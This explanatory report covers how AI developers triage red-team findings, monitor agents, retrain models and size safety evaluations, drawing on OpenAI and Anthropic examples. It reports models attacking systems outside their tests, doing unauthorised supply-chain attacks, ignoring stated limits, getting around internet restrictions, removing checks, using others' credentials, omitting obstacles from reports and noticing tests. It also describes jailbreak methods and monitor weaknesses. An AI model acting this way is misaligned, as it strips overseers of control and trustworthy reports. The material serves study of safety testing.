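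Companies do not yet have a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, but did not describe the levels or criteria. Such a scale could help outsiders compare one company's "critical" jailbreak with another's. But the graders in Wan's study would still disagree unless the scale also defined what counts as a harmful answer.

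### The cμ rule

Experts should sometimes examine a less severe finding first if it takes much less time. Suppose an expert has two findings to examine. Finding A causes 10 units of harm per hour until it is resolved and takes five hours to examine. Finding B causes 4 units per hour and takes one hour. If she starts with A, she finishes A after five hours and B after six, so the total harm is 10 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 74. If she starts with B, the total is 4 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 64. Starting with B delays A by one hour, which adds 10 units of harm, while starting with A delays B by five hours, which adds 20.

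Operations researchers call the general version the cμ rule, where c is the harm from each hour of waiting and μ is the number of such items the expert could finish in an hour. Under this rule, the expert always takes the item with the highest c × μ. This is 10 × 1/5 = 2 for A and 4 × 1 = 4 for B. The rule minimises the average harm from waiting if one person handles the queue, harm grows steadily with time, and the team can estimate both numbers.

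A possible catastrophe may not fit these conditions. Suppose finding C might be a usable recipe for a pathogen, and would take an expert 40 hours to check. If the team puts the harm from waiting at 40 units an hour, cμ is only 1, so C goes behind both A and B. If findings like B keep arriving fast enough to fill the expert's day, nobody will ever examine C.

The team may have chosen too low a cost for C. If there is a 1% chance that the recipe works, and a working recipe would cost 100,000 units an hour, the expected cost is 1,000 an hour and cμ is 25, so C goes first without breaking the rule. But the probability and the hourly cost are both guesses, and with these numbers, as with severity weights, enough minor harms can add up to equal a disaster. The cost may also grow unevenly, since an unfixed failure might do no harm before the release date and enormous harm afterwards.

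A company can therefore reasonably send any finding that might be catastrophic straight to a specialist, whatever its cμ value. The criteria for doing so need to be narrow, or false alarms will take up specialists' time and delay everything else.

### Triage against the clock

A company can also make waiting less dangerous by stopping suspicious activity before anyone knows whether the suspicion is right. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face led it to pause some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the rule works. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. This takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The investigators check the model's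 reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all use with tools.

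Normally, a suspicious activity continues while its alert waits in a queue. Under OpenAI's rule, the activity stops if nobody can clear it in time, so a shortage of triage staff slows research instead of letting possible breaches continue. This gives researchers a good reason to want more accurate detectors, but also a reason to dismiss alerts too quickly. Requiring a conclusive answer should discourage hasty dismissals, although OpenAI didn't say who checks the teams' decisions or how many alerts turn out to be false.

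OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. That is also a long time for an AI agent, which could have up to an hour before anyone stops it.

OpenAI leaves some of this triage to Astra's users. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. Users know what they asked for, but they may approve an action just to get on with their work. In other settings, such as software that connects directly to the model, the task stops. OpenAI also said it would use a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate and address new findings from red-teaming, but it gave no target times.

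### The backlog in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing provides unusually detailed public figures on what happens when a model finds problems faster than people can check them. The flaws are in ordinary software, not in an AI model, but the steps are similar. An outside security firm reproduces each flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, who then have to design a patch. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), and the November figures come from an Anthropic dashboard (2026).

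| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the models found about 640 possible flaws a week and the outside firms reviewed about 190. The number without an outside review rose from 21,119 to 31,590. At about 190 a week, the firms would need more than three years to review those, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic sends some flaws to maintainers without this review, including 3,225 of the 5,087 reported by November.

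Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step. They limit how many flaws it can verify, but maintainers' capacity probably limits how many get fixed. Maintainers received about 150 reports a week between May and November and patched about 23. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. More triage would mostly have lengthened their queue. The patch figure may understate how many flaws maintainers will fix, because patches take time and Anthropic says it probably misses some that are released without an announcement.

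Waiting also wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. Duplicates were another problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November, partly because many reported flaws duplicated the company's other findings.

Outsiders have questioned the numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software vulnerabilities, found that the dashboard listed 421 patches but Anthropic's public ledger showed only 202. He also doubted the high share of findings that Anthropic counts as real, which includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. He cited the software project curl, led by Daniel Stenberg. Of the five findings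 its team received, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. The outside firms also review the most serious-looking findings first, so their 94% confirmation rate may not hold for the rest.

Repairs were much faster when the recipients of the findings owned the software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for checking their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source software being maintained by volunteers, who have to coordinate each disclosure. AI developers also own their models, but they can rarely fix them by correcting a few lines of code.

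## Fixing, retraining and testing again

A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Engineers can rarely identify which weights produced a dangerous answer. The faster fix is to control how people use the model and leave its weights unchanged. Further training is slower and may change behaviour unrelated to the failure.

### Fixes that leave the model unchanged

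The fastest fix is to block the account of someone who misuses the model. This stops one attacker, but anyone else who finds the weakness can still use it. Blocking accounts also helps little before the model has public users. Developers can also restrict an account without closing it. If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of its cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model, so OpenAI can apply the restriction in moments but had to do the slower training work first.

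A change to a classifier applies to every user who sends a certain kind of request. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI could stop an unsafe answer while the model was still writing it, and other automated systems looked for patterns across several conversations. Engineers can make an existing classifier stricter almost at once, but they need new examples and some training to teach it a new kind of attack. A classifier can keep a bomb recipe from a user, but it cannot make a model do its job better or describe its work more honestly.

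Developers can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In August 2025, the security vendor SPLX tried more than 1,000 attack scenarios on GPT-5. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, the model's safety score was 13.6% without safety instructions and 57.1% with basic ones. Rewriting the prompt is an easy first response, but many attacks still work afterward.

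### Fixes that change the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, often on examples of the answers engineers want. It suits failures that are easy to show by example, such as giving dangerous instructions when a user asks for them as part of a film script. But the model may learn to refuse only the scripts in the examples, or to refuse all scripts about crime.

If the original training rewarded the bad behaviour, engineers need to change the rewards, or later training may bring the behaviour back. The wrong label that trained Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 48 was a small fault in the rewards. OpenAI made a much larger change for GPT-5. It had trained earlier models to comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to intend, but it trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible while keeping the answer itself safe. OpenAI found that this improved safety, especially on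 biology and cybersecurity questions that are harmless to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in detail. Even so, at least three groups said they had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release.

The slowest fix is to retrain the model from an earlier checkpoint, or from scratch, with different data or rewards. This can repair faults that come from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI's alignment work on Astra included changes to the pre-training data. A company that finds such a fault a few weeks before release will probably have to wait until the next model to fix it.

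The more of the system a fix changes, the more tests the developer has to repeat.

| Fix | Earlier results that still hold | Tests to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account | All tests of the model and its safeguards | A check that the blocking rule does not catch innocent users |
| Change a classifier | Tests of the model without safeguards | Jailbreaks against the whole system; false alarms |
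| Change the system prompt | Tests without a system prompt | Jailbreaks, harmless requests and ordinary tasks, all with the new prompt |
| Fine-tune | Human trials, if automated tests suggest that abilities have not changed | All automated tests, old attacks and some new red-teaming |
| Change the rewards | Human trials, with less confidence | The same tests, plus long tasks in which the model could cheat or overstep |
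| Retrain | None with certainty | Everything, perhaps including expert red-teaming and uplift trials |

### Why earlier results expire

A test result describes only the checkpoint that was tested. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it to handle one kind of request can affect how it handles others. GPT-5.2 Instant, an OpenAI model from December 2025, resisted a set of known jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, but OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grading. Developers therefore need to triage a drop in score after an update as they would any other finding.

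Two models can share a name. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the old version in Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) labels the two by month so that readers can tell their results apart. Updates can also come quickly. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September. Fifteen days later it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for updated versions, with sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations, health, alignment and prompt injection (hidden instructions, for example in a web page, meant to redirect a model).

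Earlier test results are still useful after a small change to a model, but they become less useful with each further change. Suppose that every new checkpoint has a 5% chance of bringing back a particular failure. The old fix then has a 95% chance of still working after one new checkpoint, but only about a 60% chance after ten without a retest.

### Regression tests

Regression tests make it practical to check old fixes after every update, because testers don't have to rediscover the failures, which took the most work the first time. Testers save each attack that once worked, along with its settings and grading rule, and a computer replays the whole collection on the new checkpoint. If a company has saved 500 attacks and tries each one 20 times, that makes 10,000 runs, but people need to read only the answers that a judge model flags.

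A failure that now occurs only 1% of the time has an 82% chance of not appearing in twenty attempts, so a clean result shows only that old failures have not fully returned. A model may also pass because its training included the same attacks. To check for this, OpenAI had a separate attacker model write half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, and used none of that model's output in training. Old attacks also become too easy, and OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from Astra's card because recent models had saturated them.

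Old attacks can't reveal new failures that the fix created, so testers also need to search for these failures. They can focus on requests similar to those engineers trained the model on, where side effects seem most likely. They can also save the slowest tests for checkpoints that the company might release.

### How many cycles fit into a testing window

Suppose a company has 28 days to test a model and starts with 100 serious failures. Each fix-and-retrain cycle takes nine days (two for diagnosis, four for training and three for retesting), so the company can complete three cycles. If each cycle removes 70% of the remaining failures, 30 are left after the first, nine after the second and about three after the third. If retesting takes eight days instead of three, each cycle takes 14 days, so the company can complete only two and nine serious failures remain.

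Because only complete cycles count, small delays can matter a lot.

| Days of retesting | Days per cycle | Complete cycles in 28 days | Serious failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 14 | 2 | 9 |

Lengthening retesting from three days to four leaves time for one fewer cycle and more than triples the number of remaining failures. Lengthening it from four days to eight makes no further difference. A manager deciding whether to speed up retesting should therefore first check whether the time saved would allow another cycle.

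The company can also retest some checkpoints more thoroughly than others. If it runs a one-day regression test after each of the first two rounds of training and the full eight-day test after the third, the three cycles take 7, 7 and 14 days, exactly 28 in total. This works only if engineers can learn enough from the one-day test to choose the next fixes. The schedule also leaves no time to fix problems found in the final test.

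Assuming that each cycle removes 70% of failures is probably optimistic, because the failures that survive one repair tend to be harder to fix. Fixes can also cause new failures. If each cycle adds five new failures, about ten remain after three cycles instead of three, and further cycles would never bring the number below about seven. Rework only added to the engineers' load in the earlier worked example, but it is more serious here because a fix that fails in the last cycle can't be redone in a later one.

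### ARES

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one automated cycle can repair. Its method addresses a weakness in a common kind of training, in which a separate reward model scores a model's answers and training pushes the model towards higher scores. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, training will not remove that behaviour and may encourage it.

ARES, published in April 2026, attacks both the main model and the reward model. An attacker model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a plausible request, such as one from a forensics expert who wants a realistic deepfake to show a jury. It also writes one harmful answer and one safe answer. The system checks whether the main model gives a harmful answer and whether the reward model scores harmful answers too highly. The worst cases are those in which both models fail, because nothing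 in the training would then correct the behaviour. ARES repairs the reward model first because its scores guide the repair of the main model.

The search took nine hours on eight GPUs and produced 4,000 samples, with a discovery rate of 63.5%. The repair took another four hours. When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired model, the discovery rate fell to 4.3%.

Results on other tests also improved, though by somewhat less. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of answers that the judge did not rate completely safe fell from 25% to 5%. Repairing only the main model left that share at 14%, although that experiment used a different number of attacks. Given these results, the 70% in the invented example seems reasonable for a first cycle.

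The repair made the model slightly too cautious. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, wrong refusals rose from 7% to 10%, still below the 11% of the model's original public version. But the researchers had included training examples to prevent needless refusals. Without these examples, the model wrongly refused 19% of the XSTest requests. A developer that counted only jailbreaks would still have preferred that version, because it gave safe answers to 99% of another set of harmful requests instead of 97%.

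Liang and colleagues think that trying to remove the remaining failures would sharply increase needless refusals, because many of those failures involve ambiguous requests. They based this on a study of the remaining cases and did not report trying a second repair. If they are right, a developer's second and third cycles would remove far less than 70% of failures.

The main model had 1.7 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than frontier models have. The attacks were single text messages, so the experiment did not cover long conversations or agents that use tools. The 13 hours did not include time for people to diagnose causes or approve the result, which a company would need before releasing a repaired model.

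### What OpenAI's jailbreak figures for Astra show

OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%.

The choice of attacks may exaggerate the difference between newer and older models' scores. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI told attacker models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, and it says those models' lower scores are "expected" for this reason. Suppose, as an invented extreme case, that two equally robust models each fail on 200 of 1,000 attacks, independently of each other. If testers keep only the 200 attacks that beat the older model, it will score 0% and the newer one about 80%. Using an attacker whose prompts were kept out of training does not solve this problem if that attacker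 also targeted the older models.

OpenAI has better evidence from a test in which attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those it used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. The real improvement is therefore probably substantial, even if the two percentages do not measure its size well.

Attackers who keep trying would succeed more than 8.5% of the time. But the system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that protect Astra in real use, and those would make attacks harder.

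Other comparisons include the safeguards but cannot show which change helped. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI describes automated attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because both the model and the safeguards had changed, separating their effects would require four tests instead of two, one for each combination of model and safeguards.

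A model can also improve on one kind of safety test and get worse on another. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack systems outside its target. Astra never did, but Sol did in 56% of tests, according to one OpenAI announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 48% for what seems to be the same evaluation, so the figure may depend on the set-up or the way of counting.

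The AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a different simulation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs it continued after the testers explicitly told it that anything not on a list was out of bounds. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its limits, but this result suggests the training did not work equally well in every setting.

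### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

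The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on hard tasks. This trade-off makes the failure hard to fix quickly. A monitor could have stopped some unauthorised actions, but it would also have interrupted legitimate work and would not have taught the model to report honestly.

OpenAI chose a slower fix. Inc. Russia reports that the company planned to retrain the same base model with new rounds of reinforcement learning and to check whether its training environments rewarded the right behaviour. A repair like this could not be finished and tested with any confidence by October.

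GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Those 50 days are a poor estimate of how long the repair took, because OpenAI had separately paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had only recently resumed. OpenAI may also have started work on GPT-6.2 before it shelved GPT-6.1.

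GPT-6.2 seems to have kept part of GPT-6.1's problem. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. GPT-6.2's reporting may still be much better than GPT-6.1's, but outsiders can't easily check. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

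OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well in some tests, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly solved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the release came with stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI warned might hinder some legitimate security research. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, so Mowshowitz takes the similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

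## Evaluation throughput: trials, compute and usable tests

Every retrained checkpoint needs new test results, and a company can collect only a limited number before the release date. Evaluation throughput is the number of valid results the company gets in a week. That number can be far lower than the number of runs, because a run is wasted if the software crashes, the grader makes a mistake or the model has already seen the answer. Throughput depends on how many trials a question requires, how much computing power each trial uses and how many tests can still tell models apart.

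### What makes a result valid

An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments and asks what each one actually measured and which claims that supports, as scientists do when they read papers.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, deals with the same problem. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on safety tests, so the claim is only as sound as those tests. Counting refusals to measure safety is a common mistake. Business Standard explains in its account of the paper that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test, but a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help. Running that test a thousand more times would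 not show whether the model helps such people.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that test scores can also depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the possible answers. Anthropic therefore recommends publishing a test's settings and statistical uncertainty, and checking AI graders against human experts.

Anthropic found more ordinary faults when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on AI research tasks: grading failures, badly formatted submissions and solutions that the task had explicitly forbidden. It judged that these faults did not change the overall picture because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. Taking the highest score protects against crashes, since one good run is enough, but not against cheating, because a forbidden shortcut may produce that score.

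Suppose a company completes 10,000 runs in a week. Crashes spoil 8% of them, grading errors spoil 15% of the rest, and a quarter of what remains comes from tests that every recent model passes. That leaves fewer than 5,900 useful results. Replacing the tests that every recent model passes would add a third to that number without any extra runs.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose a model fails in a share p of trials and the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells testers nothing about the next. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can calculate the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

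(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

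To bound a failure rate at 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is an eight-hour agent task, the trials take 240,000 hours in total. A company with 1,000 parallel environments (separate copies of the simulated computer system) would need 10 days. The table shows the time for other failure rates, also with 1,000 environments.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials | Time at 2 minutes each | Time at 8 hours each |
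|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 minutes | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 hour | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 hours | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4 days | 1,000 days |

In the previous section's hypothetical 28-day testing window, a ten-day retest would leave time for only one complete fix-and-retrain cycle. But a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still matters, because a model that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

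A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so a test designed to allow for one failure needs about 47,000 trials, or almost 16 days.

Comparing two models often takes far fewer trials than bounding a rate. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked outside systems 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. If Astra had the same tendency as Sol, the chance of ten clean tests would be less than 1 in 3,000, so ten would be enough to distinguish the models. But ten clean tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% for Astra, and even 1,000 would leave an upper bound of 0.3%. A reported zero is hard to interpret without the number of trials.

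Smaller differences take more work to detect. To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂, testers need roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 40% from 20% takes about 80 trials per model, while telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous abilities, where testers want to know whether the model can ever succeed. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of Anthropic's usual 30 runs succeeds is only 26%.

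More attempts won't help if the set-up holds the model back. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that does much of the calculation in AI training. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best result was 190 times faster than the starting code. With an experimental scaffold it was 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold improvement that Anthropic thinks would take an expert about 40 hours. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one. In the kernel test, using only the standard scaffold would have understated what Opus 4.6 could do.

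### When trials are not independent

The figure of 30,000 trials assumes that each one provides new evidence. In practice, testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each many times. Suppose they run 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 30,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%.

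Most cases are less extreme. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of repeats per scenario. The correlation ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). If ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 900.

Running the same scenarios even more often would hardly help. With 300 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 300/0.1, or 3,000. The company would need new scenarios, so it would be limited by the number of people who can write realistic ones rather than by compute.

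A temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, can also affect several runs at once. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, it repeated each task 15 times and spread the 1,335 runs over three batches at different times. This reduces the risk that one such fault affects the whole score.

Even independent trials show only how a model behaves in the kinds of situation testers included. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so developers have to rely on narrower tests and hope the results carry over.

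### Estimating failures that testers have not seen

Testers can sometimes estimate a model's failure rate without observing a failure. If they can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can calculate how likely it is to give a particular dangerous answer to a prompt. They repeat this for many prompts and focus on the highest probabilities, because a few prompts may account for most of the risk.

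In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10 million attempts, the worst of 1,000 once in a million, and the worst of 10,000 once in 100,000. If this pattern continues, testers can predict from those 10,000 prompts that the worst of a million will produce it once in 1,000 attempts. The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of floods larger than any on record.

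Another method, called splitting, suits long agent tasks. Testers divide a rare failure into stages and measure each one separately. Suppose an agent finds a stray password in 1 of 20 runs, uses it in 1 of 25 of those runs, and hides that it did so in 1 of 20 of the runs where it used the password. The whole sequence then happens in 1 of 10,000 runs (20 × 25 × 20). Testers save the state of the runs that reach each stage and start new runs from there. With 400 runs per stage, they could get a rough estimate from 1,200 runs instead of tens of thousands. They would need many different saved states, though, because runs that start from the same one are not independent.

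Both methods could save a developer weeks, but they cannot prove that a model is safe. Extrapolation assumes that the next million prompts will resemble the first 10,000, and one new jailbreak could make that assumption false. Splitting misses any route to the failure that testers did not think of. Both methods require testers to define the failure in advance.

OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that its existing tests do not cover. It gives them a lot of computing power to repeatedly change a task or its environment and watch how the model responds. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then turns confirmed findings into fixed tests. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

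### Long tasks and human baselines

Compute is easier to buy than new scenarios, but long tasks use a lot of it. At a hypothetical $20 per eight-hour run, 30,000 runs would cost $600,000 per checkpoint. A large developer could afford that for a release candidate, but perhaps not for every earlier checkpoint.

Tests of whole conversations also take more compute than single-question tests. Anthropic's November paper recommends them because people often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. Business Standard gives the example of a user who claims to want to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they describe a romance scam. Anthropic has one model play the user and react to the answers, and the tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. A conversation with ten exchanges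 takes 20 model calls plus grading to produce one result, while a single-question test takes one call plus grading.

Developers can save money by making a model think less, but this lowers its scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% at maximum effort and 55.1% at low effort, where it produced 40% fewer tokens. A company that tested for dangerous abilities at low effort could underestimate what a determined user would get from the model.

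Human baselines take even longer to obtain. To interpret a model's score on a long task, testers need to know how well experts do on it and how long they take. Suppose a company has 50 tasks of 16 hours each and asks three experts to attempt each one. That takes 2,400 hours of expert work, or 60 working weeks. If each task took 160 hours, the baseline would require about 12 years of expert work. Hiring more experts would shorten the wait, but not below the four working weeks needed for a single attempt.

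METR, which compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, has already reached this limit. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and a model's score is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours, so the tests could not show how far beyond that its abilities went.

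Trials with human participants are also hard to repeat under the same conditions. In Anthropic's virology trial, people with doctorates had to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without a model's help. The table shows the results for participants who had a model.

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
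| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The models rank in the same order as the time their participants had. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than Opus 4.5, or its participants may just have needed the extra day. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions could explain some of the difference. All the groups were still far above 1.8 critical failures, below which Anthropic would no longer use this test to rule out its higher biology threshold. The uneven conditions therefore affect the comparison between models more than the conclusion about the threshold.

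### The cost of monitoring

Developers also have to monitor agents during a test, because an agent that can attack computer systems may attack ones outside the test. If monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, as OpenAI estimates for its own system, a company with a fixed supply can complete only 83% as many runs in the same time, and the ten-day test takes 12 days.

Part of this cost arises because a separate monitor has to process the whole conversation after the first model has already done so. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a method that needs less compute to detect users who misuse Claude. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's calculations for the earlier text are still in memory (the KV cache),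 so it has to process only the instruction and write a brief reply. For a conversation of 20,000 tokens, this could mean about 100 new tokens instead of more than 20,000.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system rather than with human experts. Anthropic uses the method as an additional safeguard. It would be a weaker check on a model with its own harmful aims, since such a model might not report itself.

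Safety precautions can also stop tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's internal cyber evaluations had resumed with new protections by the end of August 2026. In November, however, the company said it had temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

### Tests that have become too easy

A company with unlimited computing power would still need tests that show differences between models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cybersecurity evaluations. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, the model succeeded in 93% of single attempts, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, it solved all 37 that Anthropic ran. Anthropic left out the other three because of limited time and infrastructure problems.

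Anthropic's claim was slightly too broad, because Opus 4.6 scored 66% on CyberGym, another security benchmark, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In Anthropic's own suite, however, it solved 45 of 49 challenges across five categories, and the four it didn't solve are a poor basis for tracking the next model. Anthropic also said its staff had seen abilities in their own testing that the benchmarks did not capture.

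Very high scores also make each run less informative. Testers need about 2,300 runs of each model to distinguish one that scores 98% from one that scores 99%. On a harder test, the same two models might score 50% and 60%, and fewer than 400 runs of each would be enough.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have contained the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public more recently, between June and August 2026 according to the new benchmark's name. On this set, Astra took control of the target program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unreported flaws during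 the test, which OpenAI then had to disclose to the software's maintainers.

The new benchmark solved the immediate problem, but it has only 20 tasks. A model that solved 10 of them would score 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%. The flaws are also public, so later models may learn about them in training. OpenAI would then need another set.

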